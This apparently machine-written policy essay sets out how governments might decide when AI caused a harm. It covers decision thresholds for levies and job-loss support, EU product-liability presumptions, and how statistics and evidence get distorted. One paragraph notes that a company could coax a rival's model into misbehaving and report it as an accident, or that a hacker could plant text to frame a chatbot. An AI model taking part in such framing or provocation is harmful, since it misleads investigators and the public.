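The bond paid in full after Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025. AIR based its calculation on the storm's path and pressure, as reported by the US National Hurricane Center (World Bank, 2025). The confirmation came nine days after landfall (World Bank, *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica*, 2026). Nobody had to count the damaged houses first or work out how much climate change had strengthened the storm.

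This speed is expensive. Jamaica has since bought $200 million of new cover through a bond. Investors receive a margin of 6.75% a year, or $13.5 million, while the expected payout averages 2.48% a year, or about $5 million. In most years Jamaica will pay and get nothing back. Payouts follow a sliding scale with a minimum of 30%, so a storm that only just meets the threshold releases $60 million rather than the full $200 million.

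### How sure does a government need to be?

A government can use a parametric trigger to decide when to send money to victims, but not to establish that AI companies should pay. For responses that depend on the cause, the government has to choose a standard of proof, meaning how probable it must be that AI caused the harm before the response may start.

A simple calculation gives the answer if the government can compare the costs of its two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that AI was the cause, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is better when

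p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Rearranging this gives the standard of proof:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false alarm causes a loss of 1 and a miss causes a loss of 9, the government should act when p is above 1/10, or 10%. If a false alarm causes a loss of 6 and a miss causes a loss of 4, the threshold is 60%. Only the ratio of the losses matters, so they can be measured in dollars or any other shared unit.

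Doctors reason the same way when they treat a patient before they are certain of the diagnosis. The law article *Burden of Proof* argues that legal systems should too, by weighing the consequences of each mistake rather than relying on a slogan about how many guilty people should go free. "More probable than not", the usual standard in American and British civil courts, is correct when wrongly holding a defendant liable is as bad as wrongly clearing one. William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer would imply convicting only when the probability of guilt is at least 10/11, or about 91%.

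The following costs are invented, but they show why one standard of proof can't serve every response to AI.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Withdraw one model that may have helped to start an epidemic | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Pay cash support to the unemployed | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Charge AI companies a levy for job losses | 6 | 4 | 60% |
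| Halt all AI deployment because of job losses | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The bar for cash support is low because the recipients are out of work whether or not AI was the cause. If paying them by mistake did no harm, the bar would be zero and the government could drop the causal condition, which is the argument for a general safety net. Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, would put the harm much higher, because they think such programmes could idle millions of workers. If they were right that paying by mistake did as much harm as wrongly withholding support, the bar would be 50%. But the studies that Anthropic cites found that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work during the 2007–2009 recession and the pandemic.

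A levy requires stronger proof because a mistaken one makes companies pay for harm they didn't cause and may discourage useful products. Failing to impose a justified levy is less serious, since the government can still support the unemployed from general taxes. A halt to all deployment would also take AI away from hospitals and businesses that rely on it, and cash payments could offset much of the harm from waiting.

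Withdrawing a single model after an epidemic does little harm if the model turns out not to have been the cause, because its ordinary users can switch to another. If it was the cause, leaving it available could let someone else use it for a second attack. But attackers may also be able to switch. If a rival model would help them just as much, withdrawing the first one prevents little.

With these bars, a government can choose a response even when the evidence hasn't settled whether AI was the cause. In the earlier example, only C of the three analysts A, B and C thought AI had added at least 1.5 points to unemployment. If the government considers them equally credible, the probability is one third, which is enough for cash support but not for a levy. The invented pandemic inquiry put the chance that AI had made the difference at 32%. That is too low for a criminal conviction, but more than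 six times the probability needed to withdraw the model.

A low bar means that most responses will be mistakes, which politicians may find hard to defend. Suppose 100 towns ask for support after factory closures, and each closure has a 12% chance of being due to AI. Count a loss of 1 for each false alarm (helping a town where AI wasn't the cause) and 9 for each miss (refusing a town where it was). Helping every town produces 88 false alarms, for a total loss of 88, while refusing every town produces 12 misses, for a total loss of 108. Helping is the better policy, even though newspapers could accurately report that 88% of the money had gone to towns where AI didn't cause the closure.

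The hardest part is agreeing on how bad each error would be, because the errors hurt different people. A company facing a levy will rate a false alarm at 6 and a miss at 4. A trade union might accept the 6 but rate a miss at 9, which lowers the required probability that AI was the cause from 60% to 40%. No economic study can show which rating is right, but a legislature could settle the question by writing the standard for each response into law beforehand.

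The formula also treats AI's role as a yes-or-no question, which suits an investigation better than a levy. When the dispute is over the size of AI's share, the government can vary the levy instead of waiting until it is 60% sure of one figure.

### Starting small and keeping the way back open

A third option, besides acting and waiting, is to test first. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) gave doctors two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat without further tests above the upper one. In between, the doctor should order a test and base the decision on the result.

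In the levy example, with its costs of 6 and 4, suppose an inquiry would always find the true cause and would cost 0.5, including the cost of delay. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 4p, which exceeds 0.5 when p is above 12.5%. Imposing the levy at once has an expected cost of 6(1 − p), which exceeds 0.5 when p is below about 92%. The government should therefore hold an inquiry when p is between 12.5% and 92%. If the inquiry were slower and cost 1, the range would shrink to between 25% and 83%. A real inquiry could also reach the wrong answer, which would narrow the range further.

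Governments can also lower the standard of proof by making a response easier to reverse. AI companies could pay the levy into a separate account and get it back with interest if later data showed that AI was not the cause. If this cut the cost of a false alarm from 6 to 1, the probability required would fall from 60% to 20%. The three analysts' one-third probability would then be enough to start collecting the levy, but not to spend it.

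A halt could likewise begin as a 30-day pause on new releases that ended automatically unless the evidence by then met a higher standard. The European countries that suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine in March 2021 did something similar, and most resumed within weeks. But even a short pause can do permanent damage. Some people who missed their vaccination may have caught COVID-19, and a small company that had to withdraw its only product for a month might never win its customers back.

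A government can't easily recover cash that people have already spent on food, so in practice it can only stop future payments. Sahm's condition for later payments works this way.

Under Anthropic's second tier, a government could extend benefits as soon as unemployment reached 10%, and open an inquiry the same day into whether AI was the cause. It would limit the displacement of workers only if the findings met a standard already set in law. But the inquiry might be inconclusive, as the research on young Americans' jobs has been so far, and a company that opposed the limits could keep asking for more studies. The law would need a deadline and a rule for what happens if the inquiry has not reached a conclusion by then.

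### Presumptions of causation

A presumption of causation is a rule that requires a court or official to treat the cause as proven once the claimant has shown certain simpler facts, unless the other side proves otherwise.

The US programme that compensates people injured by vaccines has presumed causation for certain injuries since the 1980s. The government publishes a table of injuries and time limits. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a listed vaccine, for example, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. The government can rebut the claim by showing another cause. A tax on each dose, of 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the compensation, so vaccine makers contribute without anyone having to prove that they did anything wrong.

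The European Union's new Product Liability Directive contains the most important presumptions for AI. It applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A person claiming compensation must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Article 10 makes the proof easier in five situations.

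| What the court finds | What it then presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules that exist to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
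| Proof is excessively difficult for technical or scientific reasons, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would face excessive difficulty because they would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

The rule on disclosure partly solves the problem of missing logs. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court will presume that its product was defective. The claimant must still show that the defect caused the damage, or qualify for one of the last two presumptions.

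The last presumption will matter most in countries with a strict standard of proof. A German judge must normally be fully convinced of a fact, so accepting a causal link as "likely" lowers the standard considerably. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so claimants there will gain little if judges read "likely" as more than 50%.

Article 10 is less helpful to people whose main evidence is statistical. The directive covers medically recognised harm to mental health, so a chatbot user who developed psychosis could sue. But in the invented example of 3,900 such patients, between 3% and 23% of cases were attributable to the chatbot, depending on the comparison group. A court would probably not find a causal link "likely" on those figures alone. The patient would also need evidence about their own case, such as conversations in which the chatbot had encouraged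 a delusion.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not the loss of a job. A legislature that wanted a presumption for job losses would have to write its own. For example, if unemployment had risen at least twice as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in other occupations, the law could require officials to presume that AI caused the difference. AI companies would then have six months to show another cause, such as higher interest rates. If the evidence was still inconclusive, the government would keep the levy money in the separate account, whereas without the presumption it would have to give the money back.

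## Who might distort the findings, and who should settle disputes?

Suppose a law requires AI companies to pay billions of dollars unless they can show within six months that something other than AI caused a rise in unemployment. The companies will hire economists to look for another cause, and unions will hire economists to rule it out. Even honest people can disagree about what unemployment would have been without AI, but a policy triggered by harm also gives some people a reason to misrepresent the evidence.

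### Who gains from which answer

A company that would have to pay a levy gains from a low estimate of AI's effect. So does a government that relies on AI, whether for tax revenue or for choosing targets in a war. Workers claiming support gain from a high estimate, as do companies whose rivals would get the blame. Some governments would also welcome a high estimate, because it would let ministers blame AI for a recession their own policies caused.

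An AI company can benefit both from predicting large job losses and from disputing measured ones. According to casilli.fr's *Young Workers Haven’t Been Replaced by AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in May 2025 that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. Such a forecast may impress investors, and no levy depends on it, but a finding that AI has already eliminated 500,000 jobs could cost the company money.

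Two rules of thumb from the 1970s describe what tends to happen to a number when policy depends on it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control people's behaviour. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor.

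If a levy took effect once employers had attributed 10,000 job losses to AI in their layoff notices, employers would soon word their notices differently, as Goodhart's law predicts. Some might also dismiss people in batches too small to require a notice, so their staff would lose the advance warning that notices provide. This is Campbell's second danger, that using a measure to make decisions distorts the process it tracks. Both laws describe tendencies, and some measures resist pressure better than others. For example, a company can hardly change a national unemployment rate based on interviews with tens of thousands of households, though it can easily reword a form.

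### Changing the measure: Argentina's growth-linked debt

Argentina defaulted on its debts in 2001. In 2005 and 2010 it offered creditors securities that would pay extra in years when the economy did well. A payment was due only if gross domestic product (GDP) was above the level listed for that year in a table and had grown faster than the listed levels did. For 2013, the required growth was 3.22%.

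Argentina measured its own trigger through its statistics office, INDEC, which came under the Ministry of Economy. The ministry's calculations were binding on investors unless the ministry acted in bad faith, committed wilful misconduct or made an obvious error.

In March 2014, INDEC changed the base year for GDP from 1993 to 2004. Statisticians remove the effect of inflation by valuing each year's output at the prices of one base year, and they update that year from time to time, along with the list of what they count. Growth for 2013 came out at 2.93% on the new basis, and in December 2014 the ministry announced that it owed nothing. It had set money aside for a payment the year before, when its projections still used 1993 prices. A new base year can change measured growth considerably. Growth for 2008 was 6.76% at 1993 prices and 3.10% at 2004 prices.

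Investors sued in London, arguing that the contract required Argentina to rescale the table every year by the ratio of new GDP to old GDP. If growth in 2013 would have been 4% on the old basis, the required growth would fall from 3.22% to about 2.16%, because 1.0322 × 1.0293/1.04 is 1.0216. The 2.93% growth on the new basis would exceed 2.16%, just as 4% would have exceeded 3.22%. Under this reading, a change of base year could never affect whether a payment was due. But the rescaling required GDP figures at 1993 prices, which INDEC had stopped publishing. INDEC had the figures for the last quarter of 2013 and did not release them.

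In *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another*, the High Court judge, Picken (2023), agreed with the investors about the contract, and Argentina had to pay about €1.3 billion. He declined to decide whether Argentina had acted in bad faith, so no court has found that it cheated. Argentina also had good reasons to update the base year. International guidance recommends doing so every five to ten years, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had censured Argentina over its statistics in February 2013 and set a deadline for the change. The IMF thought the old method overstated GDP, so Argentina may have paid investors too much in earlier years.

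This problem is harder to prevent when the statistical decision is made honestly. Popplewell (2024), the appeal judge in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor*, pointed out that each country controls when it changes its base year and which year it changes to. A defensible statistical decision can therefore move a billion euros. The dispute was also very slow, ending almost ten years after the ministry's decision. The investors did not file their claim until 2019, and the UK Supreme Court refused Argentina's last appeal in October 2024, giving it 45 days to pay, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Argentina Rejected by UK Top Court in $1.5 Billion Bond Case* (2024).

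A change of this kind has already happened in research on AI and jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cut their adjusted estimate from about 16% to 7% or less, mainly because they matched job titles better. If a levy had depended on the figure staying above 10%, this improvement would have ended the levy. A law could require statisticians to publish the old and new versions side by side for a few years, and state in advance how to convert the threshold.

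### Withholding data

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. As with the question about jobs, METR had to estimate how fast the research would have gone without AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's main index of capabilities were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

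Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR knew this might happen and had secured the right to tell readers. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report, Anthropic refused. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, replied in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing material could speed up other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), then asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, in a letter with the same title.

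Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how one company speeds up its research would help its competitors. But readers can't tell whether an omission protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing fact. Giving the committee a full, confidential copy would protect the secrets almost as well and let someone other than Anthropic check what was left out.

METR's access did reveal a discrepancy. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they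 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for research acceleration, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The company thus wrote the threshold, held most of the evidence and decided when the threshold had been met. A company about to sell shares also has mixed motives, since rapid progress may worry regulators but please investors.

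A harm trigger would face the same difficulty whenever the evidence consisted of AI companies' records, such as records of which businesses use a model and for what tasks.

### Pressure on official statisticians

Governments can also make it risky to publish unwelcome figures. On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 (Wealth Professional, *Trump says the jobs data was “rigged”*). Hours later, President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He called the report "rigged" but gave no evidence (Camino Gonzalez, 2025, *Trump fires labor data chief over disappointing jobs report*). Economists who had served under both parties defended her (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Trump Fires Labor Statistics Head, Prompting Concerns About Data*). The bureau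 routinely revises its figures because many employers answer its survey late. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, said the commissioner does not see the numbers until staff have finished them.

McEntarfer's dismissal isn't evidence that any later figure is wrong. The bureau still publishes bad news, including a loss of 6,000 jobs in November 2026. But an official who must declare that AI has pushed unemployment past a threshold will know that she was dismissed.

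Argentina shows how much damage a government can do when such pressure works. In 2007 the government removed the person in charge of the consumer price index, and for years official inflation was far below private estimates. In 2011 it fined consultancies that published higher figures.

### Paying for doubt

By 1953, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954, American tobacco companies announced in hundreds of newspapers that they would fund research on the link. Over the next four decades, their research council gave scientists hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of the work was sound, but a lot of it concerned basic biology or other possible causes of cancer, and the companies could keep saying that scientists needed to learn more. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote of the strategy in 1969, "Doubt is our product." In 2006, an American judge found that the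 major companies had deceived the public for decades.

In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on whether secondhand smoke is harmful. Of the 31 reviews by people with links to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). Barnes and Bero also scored the quality of each review, and differences in quality did not explain the gap. Judging research purely by its methods may therefore miss bias, because a reviewer can follow good procedures, fake no data and still choose which studies to emphasise.

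Research on AI and jobs has conflicts of interest on both sides. Iscenko and Curto Millet wrote a leading critique of the job-loss findings and are economists at Google, which sells AI. They state their employer at the top of the article. Brynjolfsson and colleagues depend on data from Anthropic and ADP, and Fortune (2026) reports that Brynjolfsson has since partnered with ADP's research arm. The blog casilli.fr, which is openly hostile to the study, finds no formal link between Brynjolfsson and Anthropic but criticizes his ties to Workhelix, a company that advises businesses on which tasks AI can do. Both sides also use exposure scores from a team that included OpenAI staff.

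None of this shows that anyone's results are wrong. The Google economists point out that hiring freezes shrink the youngest age group even when employers don't single it out, and any reader can check that arithmetic. The Stanford team accepted part of the economists' argument about timing and later published a revision that greatly reduced its own adjusted estimate. Researchers trying to protect a conclusion would probably have done neither. The evidence about Claude is easier to doubt because Anthropic decides how to classify its users' conversations, but the main gap between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI doesn't depend on that evidence.

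Outsiders can't easily repeat either side's calculations, which is the larger problem. ADP controls the payroll records. Iscenko and Curto Millet use job advertisements from Lightcast, a commercial supplier, and their claim that junior and senior posts fell in parallel depends on Lightcast's proprietary method of telling the two apart. The exposure scores are public, but both sides rely on them, so an error in the scores could mislead both, and comparing their results would not reveal it.

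### Staging or mislabelling an event

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. In 2017, a draft of the next edition ranked China 85th. The bank was then negotiating an increase in its capital and wanted China's support. Staff first considered changing the method, for example by including Hong Kong's results, and then altered some of China's data. The published report ranked China 78th, the same as the year before.

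Employees reported irregularities in 2020, and a law firm hired by the bank published its findings in September 2021. The firm concluded that Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, and aides to the bank's president had pressed for a better ranking for China. Georgieva, who was leading the IMF when the findings came out, denied wrongdoing and kept her job there. The bank abandoned the report. Outsiders could not have spotted the altered entries from the ranking, because readers expected China to be 78th.

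An accuser can also stage the harm. In 1992, the NBC programme *Dateline* showed a General Motors pickup truck catching fire in a crash test. The crew had attached small rocket engines to ensure that leaking fuel ignited, and NBC apologised on air after General Motors sued. Yet in 1994 the US transportation secretary announced an initial finding that the trucks had a safety defect. Investigators who discover that an event was staged still have to check whether the danger it was meant to illustrate is real.

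Misrepresenting AI's role in a harm can take very little effort. Employers already overstate or understate AI's part in layoffs to suit their audience. A hacker could leave text in a program that makes it look like the work of a particular chatbot, and a company could coax a rival's model into misbehaving and report the result as an accident. Investigators would need the developer's logs to detect either trick, and they may not have access to them.

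### What each safeguard can do

An independent body could make the estimates instead of the companies and the government, but it would need a legal right to the data. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Evaluators who depend on a company's consent also have a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR still found in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

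Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a sensible minimum: evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. This rule would not cover jobs that evaluators may want later. In Britain, the chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep the public post. The chair of a parliamentary committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). A law could bar officials from working for AI companies during their term and for two years afterwards, although this would put off some of the few people with the right skills.

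The body also needs protection from the government. A four-year term did not protect McEntarfer from being fired. The law could let a president remove the head only for serious misconduct and only with the legislature's consent. But a head who is hard to remove can persist in a mistake, so someone else must be able to correct the findings.

Fixing the method and the computer code beforehand, as World Weather Attribution does, restrains the analysts, but companies can then see exactly what the code counts, which makes the count easier to manipulate. The method will also become outdated as jobs change. One compromise is to let changes take effect only the following year and to run both the old and new versions in the meantime.

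Using several measures makes manipulation harder. Iscenko and Curto Millet recommend watching wages and job advertisements as well as employment, and using more than one measure of exposure. Suppose each of three measures has a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 70% chance of detecting a real shock. If the trigger requires at least two of them and their errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm falls to 2.8% and that of detection rises to 78%. If all three rely on the same faulty exposure scores, their errors will tend to coincide and most of this advantage will disappear. Requiring all three would be worse for workers, because independent measures would then detect only 34% of real shocks.

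If the body uses the median of experts' estimates rather than the average, each analyst has less reason to exaggerate. When analysts A, B and C disagreed about unemployment, C could have raised their average from 1.1 points to the required 1.5 by claiming 3.2 points instead of 2.0, but the median would have stayed at 1.0. Whoever appoints the panel could still shift the median by choosing members with known views.

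Rival researchers can also work together under a protocol they sign before seeing the results, an approach psychologists call adversarial collaboration. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising with income at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later found no such limit. He and Kahneman reanalysed the data with a third researcher, Barbara Mellers, as referee, and in 2023 they jointly reported that happiness levels off only among the least happy fifth or so of people. But neither man had billions of dollars at stake, and economists working for a company that does may refuse to agree to any test they could fail. The law would need to let the independent body choose the test if the teams can't agree.

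If an inquiry reaches its deadline without an answer, the default outcome should go against whoever holds the missing data, since otherwise they could benefit from withholding it. Refunding a provisional levy is an imperfect correction, because a company may have raised its prices to cover the levy, and the refund would go to the company, not to its customers.

Both sides also need a right of appeal. To avoid a second ten-year dispute, the law could limit appeals to whether the body followed its own method, set a deadline for the court, and keep the body's decision in force until the court rules. However, the court then could not correct a method that was wrong from the start.

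### One dispute from first signal to final ruling

Suppose a country combined these rules. Its law starts income support as soon as two of three measures show unusual job losses in exposed occupations, whatever the cause. AI companies must pay $10,000 for each job lost to AI, but only if AI has eliminated at least 500,000 jobs. An independent statistics office estimates those losses. It may collect the levy into a separate account if the chance that losses have reached 500,000 is at least 20%, and the government may spend the money only if that chance is at least 60% in the final finding.

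On day 0, payroll records and benefit claims cross their limits, although the household survey does not, and income support begins. On day 15, the office orders the five largest AI companies to show it which industries use their models and for what. Four do so in a secure room. The fifth refuses, so under the law's default the office assumes that the fifth company's customers cut jobs at the highest rate found among the other companies' customers. The true rate is lower, and on day 50 the fifth company hands over its data to prove it.

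On day 60, the office publishes its first estimate and begins collecting the levy. Two teams, one chosen by the companies and one by the unions, then work under a protocol they signed the previous year. The companies' team blames interest rates for most of the losses and attributes only 350,000 lost jobs to AI, while the unions' team attributes 900,000. The protocol requires them to compare occupations that respond equally to interest rates but differ in exposure to AI. The comparison gives a joint estimate of 600,000, which the office adopts on day 180. A company appeals, and the court finds that the office counted 40,000 jobs twice.

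| Day | Decision | Jobs lost to AI (95% interval) | Chance of at least 500,000 | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | First estimate | 800,000 (300,000 to 1,300,000) | 88% | $8 billion, held in the account |
| 180 | Office's ruling | 600,000 (350,000 to 850,000) | 78% | $6 billion, with $2 billion returned |
| 240 | Court's ruling | 560,000 (310,000 to 810,000) | 68% | $5.6 billion, with another $0.4 billion returned |

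The chances are calculated by assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. The whole dispute takes eight months, and nobody who lost a job has to wait for the result.

The 60% rule would still give the companies a strong reason to contest small details. If the court had removed another 30,000 jobs, the estimate would have been 530,000 and the chance about 59%, so the companies would have got back the entire levy, more than $5 billion. If the levy were instead $10,000 for each job in the estimate above 400,000, the same correction would save them $300 million.

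The procedure would also miss an error that everyone shared. If the exposure scores left out an occupation that AI had hit hard, both teams would undercount the losses, and the court would find that the office had followed its method. The law could therefore require the office to reopen its finding once, two years later, using a different measure of exposure, and refund or collect the difference.
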